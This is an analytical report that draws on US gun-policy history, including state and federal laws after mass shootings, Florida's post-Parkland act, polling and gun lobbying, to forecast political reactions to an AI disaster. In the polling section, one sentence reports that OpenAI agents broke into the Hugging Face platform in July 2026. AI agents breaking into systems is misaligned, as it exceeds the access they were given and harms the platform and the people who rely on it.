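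According to a footnote in the paper, legislatures of both parties passed significantly more laws tightening gun control after shootings that killed ten or more people. This is the result most relevant to an AI disaster. A disaster with at least 100 people dead or seriously injured would be far larger than the typical shooting in the data, so this result may be a better guide than the average across all shootings. But it rests on only 11 cases, each covering one state in one year, and the paper tests several cut-offs for the number of deaths, which makes a chance finding more likely. Forecasters should therefore give it only a little weight.

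### Changed minds or stronger majorities

A shock can produce laws by persuading legislators to vote for a measure they used to oppose. It can also move the subject up the agenda without changing anyone's opinion, so that the majority passes more of what it already wanted. The first effect should move policy in the same direction everywhere, while the second should move it in whatever direction the party in power prefers.

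The loosening under Republicans looks much more like the second. Many Republicans believe that armed citizens stop killers, so they see a massacre as a reason to let more people carry guns. After a gunman killed ten people at Santa Fe High School in 2018, Texas expanded a programme that trains school staff to carry weapons. The Fulcrum noted that Texas stopped requiring a licence to carry a handgun in 2021, two years after the shooting at a Walmart in El Paso. After that long, other causes may matter more than the shooting.

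There is no sign that Democratic legislatures tightened their gun laws more than usual after a shooting, as they should have if attention simply helped whichever party was in charge. Luca and colleagues suggest that Republicans "owned" the gun issue in those years, because gun-rights supporters were better organised and more likely to write letters or give money. A majority may need organised supporters who are ready to press for a law after such an event, as well as the votes to pass it.

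That balance has shifted since 2014, when the data end. Sandy Hook led to a larger and better-funded gun-control movement, and in 2020 states passed 42 laws tightening gun rules and 14 loosening them, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. These totals have no comparison group, so they can't show that shootings caused the change, but they suggest that the pattern of 1990 to 2014 was not permanent.

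Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, used the votes of 14,585 state legislators from 2011 to 2022 to test whether mass shootings change legislators' minds. Any effect should be easiest to see in those whose own districts have suffered one. They started from about 15,000 gun bills that the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, had rated as strengthening, weakening or not affecting gun control, and compared legislators in pairs to see who voted more often for restriction. In their model, the log-odds that legislator *i* is more supportive of restriction than legislator *j* equal the gap between their positions, λ_i − λ_j, so no gap means a 50 per cent chance and a gap of one means about 73 per cent. They then converted the positions to a general left–right scale, on which a lower score means more support for gun control.

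The data cover 90 legislators before and after a shooting in their district, across 53 shootings. Compared with legislators who had no shooting in their district, their average score moved by 0.024, on a scale where the typical spread between legislators is 0.73. The margin of error rules out an average shift of more than about a fifth of that spread. Legislators in neither party shifted their scores. Extending the area to 100 miles around the shooting made no difference, and neither did looking only at school shootings or at shootings that killed nine or more. Voters also didn't replace their representatives with people who voted differently on guns.

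News reports after Sandy Hook described two local Republicans breaking with their party to support Connecticut's new law. The scores of one of them, state senator John McKinney, did shift a lot towards gun control. But Chen and Kappelman found that shifts of this size were common among legislators with no shooting in their district. The yearly scores also place most of McKinney's shift in 2012, and the shooting did not happen until that December. His apparent change of position may have been mostly noise.

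The method would hardly detect a shift by a whole chamber, because the researchers recalibrated the scores for each state and year against a fixed measure of ideology. The scores also depend on bills that reached a vote, and party leaders largely decide which ones do. So the study gives good evidence that a local tragedy seldom shifts a legislator's voting relative to colleagues, but much less evidence on whether leaders might change the party's position. One California Republican told the researchers that party leaders had threatened that each tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars in campaign help, though the researchers couldn't confirm this.

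### Congress, federal agencies and the courts

A federal gun law has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, and then survive in court. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to block a vote. Poliquin, who co-wrote the study of state laws, explained in The Conversation in 2021 that a major gun bill would probably need at least ten Republican senators. None of the 30 states with a Republican legislature had banned assault weapons, so a senator from one of them had little reason to support a national ban.

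The 1994 assault weapons ban followed several massacres, including the killing of five children at a school in Stockton, California, in 1989 and of eight people at a San Francisco law firm in July 1993. The House approved the ban in May 1994 by 216 votes to 214, and President Bill Clinton signed it that September as part of a large crime bill. It covered named models, other semi-automatic guns with certain military features, and new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Manufacturers soon sold versions without the banned features.

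Supporters of the 1994 federal assault weapons ban had accepted a ten-year limit, known as a sunset clause. Bills can be blocked at many stages in Washington, and at first this protected the ban. After Republicans won Congress in November 1994, the House voted in 1996 to repeal it, but the Senate never took up the bill. In 2004 the same obstacles prevented renewal. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban for another ten years, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and it failed by 90 votes to 8. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban expired.

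The ban expired under its sunset clause, but it might never have passed without the clause, since one changed vote in the House would have defeated it. A sunset clause also does little harm when nobody is organised to fight renewal. Congress put one in its 1988 law against guns that metal detectors can't find, and has renewed that law repeatedly.

In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook shooting, the Senate voted on a proposal to require background checks for sales at gun shows and over the internet. Its sponsors, Democrat Joe Manchin and Republican Pat Toomey, both had good ratings from the National Rifle Association. Polls showed overwhelming public support. The Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor, but the proposal needed 60 votes to pass. Even with 60, it would have gone to a House under Republican control.

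In October 2017 a gunman killed 60 people at a concert in Las Vegas. He had fitted some of his rifles with bump stocks, attachments that use a rifle's recoil to fire it almost as fast as a machine gun. Even the NRA called for some regulation. Congress did not pass a ban, and the Trump administration wrote a rule instead. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which had allowed many of the devices, reclassified them as machine guns, and from March 2019 owners had to destroy them or hand them in.

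In June 2024, the Supreme Court struck down the bump stock rule by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill*. Federal law defines a machine gun as one that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", and the majority held that a rifle with a bump stock does not do that. The decision was based on this definition, not on the constitutional right to own guns, and Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that Congress could change the law. Four days later, Senate Democrats tried to pass a ban without a full vote, but a single Republican blocked the attempt.

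The rule had lasted a little over five years when the court struck it down, nearly seven years after the attack. It had let the government respond without Congress, but it had also reduced the pressure on Congress to act while the killings were still in the news. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld an ATF rule on kits for building untraceable guns, because it found that the existing law was broad enough to cover at least some of them. Whether such a rule survives depends on how well an old statute fits the new danger, and officials in a hurry may have to stretch the statute.

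**The 2022 act after Uvalde.** In May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Ten days later another gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Both killers were 18 and had bought their rifles legally. Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act within about a month, and 15 Republican senators voted for it. It was the most significant federal gun law in almost thirty years, partly because Congress had passed so few significant gun laws in that time.

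The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 banned no guns and left the minimum age for buying a rifle at 18. It required longer background checks for buyers under 21, created new offences for gun trafficking and for buying a gun on someone else's behalf, and extended a ban on gun ownership to more people convicted of domestic violence. Much of the rest of the act funded mental health care, school safety and state programmes such as red flag laws, which let a judge order the temporary removal of guns from a dangerous person. The requirement to search juvenile records in background checks for buyers under 21 expires in 2032. In 2025 the Education Department moved to stop about $1 billion in school mental-health grants funded by the act, and states sued over the decision.

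This is roughly what veto player theory would predict. The law could go only as far as the tenth most willing Republican senator would accept, which was far short of what most Democrats wanted.

The courts have since become a bigger obstacle. Two days before President Joe Biden signed the 2022 act, the Supreme Court ruled that gun restrictions must fit the country's "historical tradition of firearm regulation". Challengers can use that test against laws passed long before the ruling, with varied results. An appeals court in Richmond upheld the federal ban on selling handguns to people aged 18 to 20, while one in New Orleans ruled against it (Chung, 2026, *US Supreme Court turns away cases testing firearm age restrictions*). A legislature responding to a disaster today can't be sure which parts of its law the courts will accept in ten years.

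### Florida after Parkland

On 14 February 2018, a 19-year-old former student killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, with a rifle he had bought legally. Twenty-three days later, Governor Rick Scott, a Republican, signed a restrictive gun law, even though Republicans had controlled both chambers of the Florida legislature for more than twenty years and the state had a reputation for loosening its gun laws.

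Florida's Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School Public Safety Act raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21. It also extended the state's three-day waiting period to rifles and shotguns, created a red flag law and banned bump stocks. The bump stock ban survived the ruling in *Cargill* because the legislature had written it into a statute instead of relying on an agency to reinterpret an existing one.

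Several things helped the act pass. The legislature was already in session, with about three weeks left, so delay would have meant doing nothing that year. Surviving students went to the state capital within a week to lobby in person. The act also included a programme for arming some school staff, which Republicans wanted, and about $400 million for school safety and mental health. It still passed the Senate by only 20 votes to 18, and many Democrats voted against it because of the programme to arm staff.

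Florida's 2018 act is the best American evidence that a shock can get a party to pass a law it would normally reject. It is less clear how far Republicans' views changed. In 2019 the legislature let classroom teachers join the armed-staff programme, and in 2023 it allowed people to carry concealed guns without a permit. Republicans seem to have made a large exception under extreme pressure and then returned to their usual policy. The model used by Luca and colleagues covers only laws passed in the calendar year after a shooting, so it would have included the 2019 change but not the 2018 act.

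The Florida House began trying in 2023 to lower the minimum age for buying rifles and shotguns back to 18. It passed a bill to do so by 78 votes to 34 in 2025, according to The Capitolist's *House Passes Bill Lowering Firearm Purchase Age to 18*. It passed another by 74 to 37 in January 2026, nine months after a deadly shooting at Florida State University in which the suspect was 20. That was at least the fourth such vote, according to WPTV's *Florida House again passes bill to lower long gun purchase age*. The bill died in a Senate committee on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's official record for *HB 133* (2025).

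Turnover helps explain why the House changed course. Florida limits its representatives to eight consecutive years, so almost nobody who voted on the act in 2018 was still in the House by 2026, and the House had lost most of whatever those members learned from Parkland. The age limit has survived in the legislature because both chambers must vote to repeal it.

Florida's attorney general, who would normally defend the act in court, has also opposed its age limit. James Uthmeier, who took office in 2025, announced just after a federal appeals court upheld the limit that he considered it unconstitutional and would not defend it. He later asked the Supreme Court to take the case and strike down the law (WUSF, 2025). The Supreme Court declined in June 2026, so the limit stands.

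The waiting period may be in more danger. The NRA and others are suing to end it, and Uthmeier is siding with them (Soule 2026, *Florida's gun waiting period could end as state AG sides with challengers*). Knighton (2026) complained on a gun-rights site, in *NRA, State of Florida Agree Waiting Periods Unconstitutional*, that the judge had still not ruled at the start of November although both sides agreed that the waiting period was unconstitutional. A state that lost such a case would normally appeal. If Florida chose not to, one trial judge could end a restriction that the legislature had never repealed.

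The age limit will count as durable if it lasts until March 2028, when the act will be ten years old. If the House keeps passing its bill every year, the Senate will have to refuse it twice more before then.

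## How public opinion moves after a shooting, and what polls show about AI

Florida's legislators acted while surviving students were lobbying them in person. After most shootings, the pressure has to come from the wider public, and it is usually weak. Mass shootings have changed few Americans' views on guns, and much of the rise in national support for stricter laws has usually faded within a year. Even very broad support often fails to produce a law, because few people base their vote on gun policy. Americans are much less divided by party over AI than over guns. In polls from 2024 and 2025, most wanted AI regulated, but hardly any named it as the country's main problem.

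### Living near a shooting

*Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* (Newman and Hartman, 2019) used an autumn 2010 survey that asked 55,400 American adults whether laws on firearm sales should be stricter, less strict or unchanged. About 42 per cent chose stricter. Newman and Hartman measured how far each person's ZIP code was from the nearest mass shooting since 1966. After controlling for party, income, the number of local gun shops and other factors, they estimated that a person living in a ZIP code where a mass shooting had occurred had a 39 per cent chance of wanting stricter laws, compared with 32 per cent for a person at the greatest distance, in Alaska.

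That seven-point gap is small compared with the effect of local gun culture. The chance was about 40 points lower in the areas with the most gun shops per head than in those with the fewest. Newman and Hartman report the seven-point estimate as statistically significant, but by their rounded figures it is 1.94 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Still, several details are consistent with a real effect. Larger shootings made more difference, while those with fewer than five people killed or injured, and those over twenty years old, made none. Living near a shooting also had no clear effect on views about abortion, climate change, gay marriage or immigration. Republicans responded at least as much as Democrats, so on this evidence a nearby shooting brings the parties slightly closer together.

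A single survey compares different people, however, and people who live near mass shootings tend to live in denser, more liberal places. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured but not for the rest. Interviewing the same people twice gets around much of this problem. Suppose the support of person *i* at time *t* is

support_it = α_i + λ_t + β·Near_it + error_it

where α_i stands for everything about the person that stays the same, λ_t for changes across the whole country, and β for the effect of a shooting nearby. Subtracting the first answer from the second removes α_i, so lifelong liberals who happen to live near a shooting no longer make it look as if the shooting changed their minds. The method still assumes that people near and far would have changed by the same amount if the shooting had not happened.

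In 2012 the survey team reinterviewed 9,500 of the same people. Newman and Hartman counted 621 of them as newly exposed, because a shooting since their first interview had happened within 100 miles of their home and closer than any earlier one. These people had become about six points more likely than the others to want stricter gun laws.

David Barney and Brian Schaffner disagreed with that way of counting because it left out anyone who already lived closer to an older shooting. They added a third round of interviews from 2014 and counted everyone who had a new shooting nearby. The average effect was then too small to distinguish from zero. Democrats had moved towards gun control and Republicans away from it, with "no net movement" overall, according to Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (2019). The split appeared among people living within 25 miles of a shooting.

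Newman and Hartman replied in *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data* (2019) that neither side had counted correctly. By the wider count, 2,592 people had a new shooting within 100 miles, but 64 per cent of them had already lived through another nearby in roughly the previous five years. If the first shooting changes people's minds and later ones add little, including these people would hide the effect. With them excluded, exposure raised the odds of wanting stricter laws by 27 per cent in one model and 41 per cent in another. If support started at 42 per cent, it would rise to between 48 and 51 per cent.

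The reply is less convincing than those figures suggest. When Newman and Hartman also excluded people exposed in the previous ten years, which should have made the test cleaner, the increase in the odds in the first model shrank to 5 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Yet the number of exposed people had fallen only from 928 to 775. A result this sensitive to a small change in the sample is a weak basis for a forecast.

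All these researchers also used interviews two years apart, which would miss a surge of feeling that lasted a few weeks. Baxter-King (2024), in *The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity*, had nearly 500,000 interviews from weekly surveys between July 2019 and January 2021, a period with ten mass shootings. The surveys reached different people each week, so he compared residents of the same ZIP codes before and after a shooting and weighted the groups to match in age, party, gun ownership and other respects. His 100-point scale combined support for background checks, a ban on assault rifles, a limit on magazines and a ban on all guns. Among people within ten miles of a shooting, support changed by less than a tenth of a point over the next ten weeks. The margin of error rules out a rise of more than about two points, and support did not shift in either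 party.

Baxter-King's study provides the strongest evidence of the group on local effects because of its size and timing, but its local analysis leaves out the two deadliest attacks of the period, which a forecaster would most want to know about. Those attacks, in El Paso and Dayton on consecutive days in August 2019, came too soon after the surveys began. He could include them only in his national comparison, where support for gun control again stayed the same.

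One finding about shootings suggests that an AI disaster might change public opinion more than a shooting does. Baxter-King describes work by Yamauchi (2020), who found that a nearby shooting led some people with no opinion on gun laws to form one, mainly in places with no other shooting in the previous decade. By late 2012 nearly every American had heard the arguments about guns many times, but far fewer people have settled views on whether the state should license AI models. A first AI disaster would also come before people had become used to such events.

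### Why national polls rise and fall

National polls seem to contradict all this. The Guardian's *US public support for stricter gun controls often increases* (2022) charted about two decades of polling and found that support often went up after the deadliest shootings. Gallup, which has asked about the sale of firearms since 1990, recorded these shares of Americans wanting stricter laws:

| Shooting | Last poll before | First poll after | The following October |
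|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook, December 2012 | 43% (October 2011) | 58% (December 2012) | 49% (2013) |
| Parkland, February 2018 | 60% (October 2017) | 67% (March 2018) | 61% (2018) |
| Uvalde, May 2022 | 52% (October 2021) | 66% (June 2022) | 57% (2022) |

In each case, more than half of the increase had disappeared by the following October. After Uvalde, that took only four months. Some of the increase may have had other causes, since the earlier polls were taken several months before the shootings, and more than a year before Sandy Hook.

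*Critical Events and Attitude Change* (Rogowski and Tucker, 2018) found no rise in support for gun control after the Sandy Hook shooting. A survey of a national panel was already under way when the shooting happened. Support was 22.0 per cent among people who answered before the shooting and 21.6 per cent among those who answered afterwards. Among 1,066 people who answered before the shooting and again in January, support fell from 21.9 to 18.0 per cent. There was also no sign of the parties moving apart. Democrats became a little less supportive and Republicans a little more, by amounts that could easily be due to chance.

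The wording of the question explains much of the conflict with Gallup. Rogowski and Tucker's survey asked whether federal law should ban handguns for everyone except the police, which is far more than Congress was considering. In Gallup's polls, Sandy Hook sharply increased support for "stricter" gun laws but not for a handgun ban, which 26 per cent supported in 2011 and 24 per cent just after the shooting.

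The same is likely after an AI disaster. A poll that found 85 per cent of people in favour of "stronger rules" would be weak evidence of support for a law that stopped companies releasing new models, especially if millions of people used those companies' existing models at work.

School shootings have raised support for stricter gun permits among both Republicans and Democrats, while other mass shootings have tended to raise it only among Democrats. An AI disaster that killed children might therefore produce more agreement between the parties than one that destroyed a billion dollars of property, although the forecast counts both as disasters.

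### Support and salience

A policy can have wide support in polls but low salience, meaning that it has little effect on how people vote. Background checks on gun buyers are an example. More than 80 per cent of Americans support universal checks, according to Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges*, but Congress has never required them, and the Senate blocked even a narrower proposal in 2013.

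A senator might ignore a majority of that size if the minority cares more about the issue. Suppose 80 per cent of voters favour a law and 20 per cent oppose it. If 5 per cent of the supporters and 30 per cent of the opponents would change their vote because of it, a politician who backs the law gains 4 per cent of the electorate and loses 6 per cent. These figures are invented, but backing the law would lose votes overall whenever the minority cared enough more than the majority.

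Some of the support for background checks is also weaker than polls suggest. In November 2016 voters in Maine rejected a proposal for wider checks by about 52 per cent to 48, and Nevada's voters approved a similar one by less than a point. Support in both states was far below what national polls implied. Some supporters evidently change their minds once a campaign spells out the details and drawbacks. Salience can't explain the gap, because the people voting had the question in front of them.

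Baxter-King measured the salience of gun policy separately from support for it. His surveys asked people to choose between packages of policies on different subjects, and he counted how often they picked the package containing the gun policy they preferred. Someone who tells a pollster they favour background checks but always chooses the package with lower taxes has a weak preference on guns. Most shootings did not change how strongly people felt about gun policy. After El Paso and Dayton, which together killed or injured more than 80 people, Americans became about four percentage points more likely to choose the package with their preferred gun policy. An attack in Odessa, Texas, at the end of the same month had about 40 per cent as many casualties and produced no such change.

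The El Paso and Dayton result is probably the most useful number here for an AI forecast, since it suggests that only an exceptional event changes how much people care. But it comes from a single pair of attacks, and opponents of gun control also came to care more. Even then, the shootings did not affect whether people intended to vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump.

Attention can rise sharply without leading to political action. In *Mobilize for Our Lives*, Hassell, Holbein and Baldwin (2020) studied 147 school shootings between 2006 and 2015 and found little or no effect on voter registration, turnout or election results. In the model that included all the shootings, the median change in registration was less than a thousandth of a standard deviation. Most of these shootings killed one person or nobody, so it isn't surprising that the typical one had little or no effect, but the findings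 on election results were much the same when the researchers looked only at mass shootings.

The appendix to *Mobilize for Our Lives* reports that Google searches for "gun control" jumped in Connecticut after Sandy Hook and even more in Florida after Parkland. Searches for "register to vote" rose much less in both states, and those increases could be due to chance.

García-Montoya, Arjona and Lacombe (2022) found that "rampage-style" school shootings raised the Democratic share of the local vote by about five points. But places where shootings happen were already becoming more Democratic, because many of them are growing towns and suburbs. The same statistical method also produces an "effect" in elections held up to twenty years before the shooting. Most of the effect disappears once each county's own trend is taken into account.

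Local voters may respond more when they can vote on guns directly. PsyPost's *Mass shootings increase local voter turnout but do not shift presidential choices* describes research that found higher turnout near shootings, especially in strongly Democratic areas, but no change in how people voted for president. But shootings before the 2016 election were associated with more support for a Californian ballot measure that required background checks for ammunition and banned possession of large magazines. A voter who favours a gun law but cares more about taxes can vote for the law and still choose a candidate based on taxes. If an AI disaster leads to restrictions without help from a legislature, this will most likely happen in a state that allows such ballot measures.

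Public attention fades quickly after a shooting, as the issue-attention cycle predicts. In March 2018, just after the Parkland shooting, 13 per cent of Americans mentioned guns when Gallup asked them to name the country's most important problem, the highest share it had recorded. By the summer the figure was back in low single digits. Florida had already passed its gun law by then, while Congress had done very little.

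### What polls show about AI

Most Americans want AI regulated. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent wanted AI developed as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024, 58 per cent were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent were more worried that it would go too far.

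The parties differed little on AI. Gallup found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep the AI safety rules. By contrast, more than eight in ten Democrats but only about three in ten Republicans usually want stricter gun laws. Pew found in June 2025 that 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life. Four years earlier, Republicans had clearly been more worried than Democrats.

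That agreement should be read cautiously, because the AI questions are not like the gun ban questions. "Rules for AI safety" is a broad phrase that people can support without giving anything up, and large majorities of both parties favour background checks too. It would be fairer to compare the gun ban questions with polls on whether the government should forbid companies to train models above a certain size, or withdraw a popular chatbot after an accident. Opinion on those measures could be much more divided, or much less favourable overall.

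When Gallup asked in 2025 about the country's most important problem, hardly anyone named AI, while large shares named the economy, immigration and the quality of government. The events of 2026 may well have raised AI's ranking, but it would have to rise a long way before the issue decided many elections.

One series of Pew polls suggests that views on AI can change quickly and stay changed without a disaster. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in late 2022, but it reached 52 per cent by the summer of 2023 and was still 50 per cent in 2025. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT, when millions of people first tried an AI chatbot and the press was full of warnings about it. A product that people keep using may hold their attention longer than a single shocking event can. If so, the gun polls would be a poor guide to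 how fast concern about AI fades, though not necessarily a poor guide to whether that concern produces laws.

All these polls came before July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They provide a baseline but can't show whether the breach changed opinion. To test that fairly, pollsters would need to repeat the same questions word for word, ideally to the same people, and then ask again six months later. They would also need to ask how much AI mattered to people's votes. The breach was a much smaller shock than the disaster in this forecast, so even if it didn't change opinion, a disaster with mass casualties still could.

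### What could divide the parties over AI

Rogowski and Tucker suggest that Sandy Hook changed so little because politicians had already taken opposite sides on guns, and people interpreted the shooting in line with their party. AI has no such fixed division yet. In July 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed federal block on state AI laws. An AI disaster could therefore move voters in both parties in the same direction more easily than Sandy Hook could.

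Opinion on AI could quickly split along party lines. Covid was new when it reached the United States in early 2020, but within months Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call it a major threat to public health. People had learned from politicians and the news what their side thought. The same could happen with AI if a president played down a disaster to protect the industry, or if the other party blamed the president for it. A partisan gap already existed in 2025, when Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Republicans held the White House then, so the gap probably had more to do with who would be regulating than with AI itself.

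Public reaction would also depend on who was blamed. After a gunman who declared allegiance to Islamic State killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, people paid more attention to terrorism and became more willing to spend money on fighting it. Their views on guns did not change, according to research by Zhang and Liu that Baxter-King describes. If a foreign government or a terrorist group used an AI system to attack a power grid, Americans might similarly ask for stronger defences and retaliation, and many would want American companies to build better AI faster. If a disaster began inside an American company, with no outside attacker to blame, it would be harder to avoid asking whether the company should have built the system at all.

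## Gun lobbies, reform movements and AI companies as organised interests

The people who would lose out under a new law are often organised before a disaster happens, while most of those who would benefit are not. In the United States, the gun lobby's influence comes more from members who vote and telephone Congress than from money, and it made many of its gains in the years between massacres. AI companies have far more money but few voters who would defend them. They would probably struggle to stop a popular law right after a disaster, but have a better chance of weakening it once public attention had moved on.

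### Why a few can beat many

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to act on a shared interest. People benefit from a good law whether or not they worked for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

Suppose a safety rule would be worth $20 to each of 10 million people and would cost five firms $20 million each. The public would gain $200 million and the firms would lose $100 million. A citizen who raises the rule's chance of passing by one in a million by giving $10 to the campaign for it can expect to gain 0.002 cents. A firm that spends $1 million to lower that chance by ten percentage points can expect to save $2 million. The firms will probably fight the rule while most citizens do nothing, even though its benefits would exceed its costs.

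This fits gun makers better than gun owners. The National Rifle Association (NRA) has had millions of members, and by the same logic each of them should have left the lobbying to the others. Olson argued that large groups survive by offering benefits that only members can get. The NRA offers magazines, shooting facilities and companionship.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson developed the idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who bears the burden of a law and who gains from it.

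| | A few people gain | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| A few people pay | Rival groups fight it out, as unions and employers do over labour law | Opponents usually win, unless an advocate can rouse the public |
| Many people pay a little | The few usually get their way, as with many farm subsidies | Parties argue about it openly, as with state pensions |

Gun control and limits on AI both impose costs on a small group and spread the benefits widely. Wilson noticed that such laws pass more often than Olson's theory suggests, usually because a skilled advocate exploits a scandal or crisis. For example, Congress passed a car safety law in 1966 after the campaigner Ralph Nader attacked the industry and General Motors admitted having had him investigated. A disaster may therefore not be enough to get a law passed if no skilled advocate makes use of it.

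### How the NRA built an identity

The political scientist Matthew Lacombe argued in *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (Good Authority, 2017) that the NRA turned gun ownership into a social identity, so that people saw it as part of who they were. Its shooting programmes, which draw over a million participants a year, taught people how to handle guns and what it meant to be a gun owner.

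Lacombe read editorials in the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman*, and letters about gun control in four newspapers, all from 1930 to 2008. Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research counts 422 editorials and more than 3,200 letters. The editorials portrayed gun owners as honest, patriotic and self-sufficient, in contrast to politicians, the media and lawyers. Nearly three-quarters of them described gun regulation as an attack on owners' identity. Almost two-thirds of the pro-gun letters used similar language, and their themes changed as the magazine's did. Fewer than a quarter of the letters supporting regulation mentioned what it would mean for the writer's own identity.

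People who take a law as a personal insult are more likely to contact Congress about it. According to Lacombe, letters and calls from NRA members far outnumbered those from gun-control supporters in the 1930s, the 1960s and 2013.

The letters can't prove that the magazine created this identity, because newspaper editors choose which letters to print. Lacombe also accepts that the NRA borrowed themes from rural life and military service. Lacombe and Howat found that people with a strong gun-owner identity were more likely to oppose regulation and to be willing to act on that opposition, whether or not they owned a gun. Contact with the NRA also predicted a stronger identity, but people who already had a strong one may be more likely to join.

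### The missing movement for gun control

Kristin Goss, another political scientist, called the American campaign for gun control a "missing movement". In her summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control*, she counts the campaign's followers in the tens of thousands, against the NRA's three to four million members. Charitable foundations avoided the subject. The large women's federations that had once spoken for ordinary citizens were in decline, including one with two million members that had supported gun control before Congress in the 1930s. Campaigners also began by lobbying for handgun bans, which provoked gun owners before the campaign had built a membership.

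Goss studied nearly 50 gun-control groups founded in the 1990s and found that 60 per cent began as a direct response to a shooting involving young people. On Mother's Day in 2000, women marched for gun control in Washington and scores of other cities, but the movement struggled to sustain its momentum for more than a few years.

The gun control movement's opponents made better use of the time between massacres. In Good Authority's *Two years after Sandy Hook, the gun control movement has new energy* (2014), Goss describes how the NRA persuaded its allies in Congress to strip funding from federal research on gun injuries. After cities and individuals began suing gun makers and dealers, 33 states banned such lawsuits, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry broad immunity. Most states also removed or severely limited their cities' power to regulate guns. These measures left campaigners with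 less evidence and fewer places where they could win restrictions. Goss thinks the 2005 law probably harmed the movement more than the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling that individuals have a right to own guns.

The movement gained money and volunteers after the Sandy Hook shooting in December 2012. Shannon Watts founded Moms Demand Action the next day, and Brookings' *Six years after Sandy Hook* explains that it later joined with a mayors' group led by Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, to form Everytown for Gun Safety. Bloomberg pledged $50 million in 2014 alone. About 140 Moms Demand Action volunteers won public office in a single midterm election, according to Duke's Polis. The groups can't be credited with all of the swing towards stricter state gun laws by 2020, because they had the most members in places where politicians were already becoming more sympathetic.

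### How much money explains

Reform groups soon matched or exceeded the NRA's spending. In the 2018 midterms, Everytown and Giffords spent at least $37 million and the NRA at least $20 million, according to WRAL, although some spending by such groups never becomes public. Raw Story reported that the main reform groups spent about $2.3 million on federal lobbying in 2023, roughly the same as the NRA. A gun-industry reporter told WUSF that by 2024 the NRA had lost over a million members after a corruption scandal. Congress still hasn't required background checks for all gun sales.

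*The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) is the best test of whether votes matter more than money. US senators serve six-year terms, and a third of seats come up for election every two years, so the researchers could compare senators at different points in their terms voting on the same bill. Democrats were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to take the pro-gun side in the last two years of a term. The shift was about 10 points when the researchers compared each senator with his or her own earlier votes. Democrats who were retiring or held very safe seats didn't shift, and neither did Republicans, who mostly agreed with gun owners already.

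Donors could explain some of this, because a senator needs money most just before an election. But the shift appeared in states where a moderate number of people subscribed to gun magazines. Democrats could safely ignore a small group of gun enthusiasts, and where the group was very large they had reason to vote with it throughout their terms. That pattern is easier to explain by votes than by donations. Spending on gun lobbying was also only about 2 per cent of what either the finance and insurance industry or the health industry spent on lobbying.

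Bouton and colleagues found no shift on abortion as elections approached. Both sides of that issue have committed voters. On the environment, where only the green side has them, Republicans moved toward that side by one or two percentage points.

Republicans may now fear gun-rights groups less than they used to. Representative Thomas Massie, whom these groups had praised as one of their best friends in Congress, lost his Kentucky primary in May 2026. They had given him $2,000 and bought no advertising. The same month, Giffords' *The Gun Lobby’s Influence Over GOP Nominating Contests Has Collapsed* (2026) reported a poll of Texas Republicans. Only 5 per cent remembered hearing during the primary campaign about Senator John Cornyn's part in the 2022 gun law, although gun groups had promised to punish him for it. Giffords wants Republicans to believe that they can safely defy the gun lobby,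 so its interpretation calls for some caution. Opposition to gun control could also remain strong even if the lobby weakens. Lacombe told the campaign-finance research group OpenSecrets that gun rights are by now partly "baked into Republican politics".

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a political network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million to spend on American elections. It works through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network wants light regulation and preemption, a single set of national rules that would override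 the states' AI laws.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). Two months later, the network's nonprofit arm had more than $50 million, and Anthropic was the only donor it had named, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions on condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit is tied to three super PACs that spend on elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

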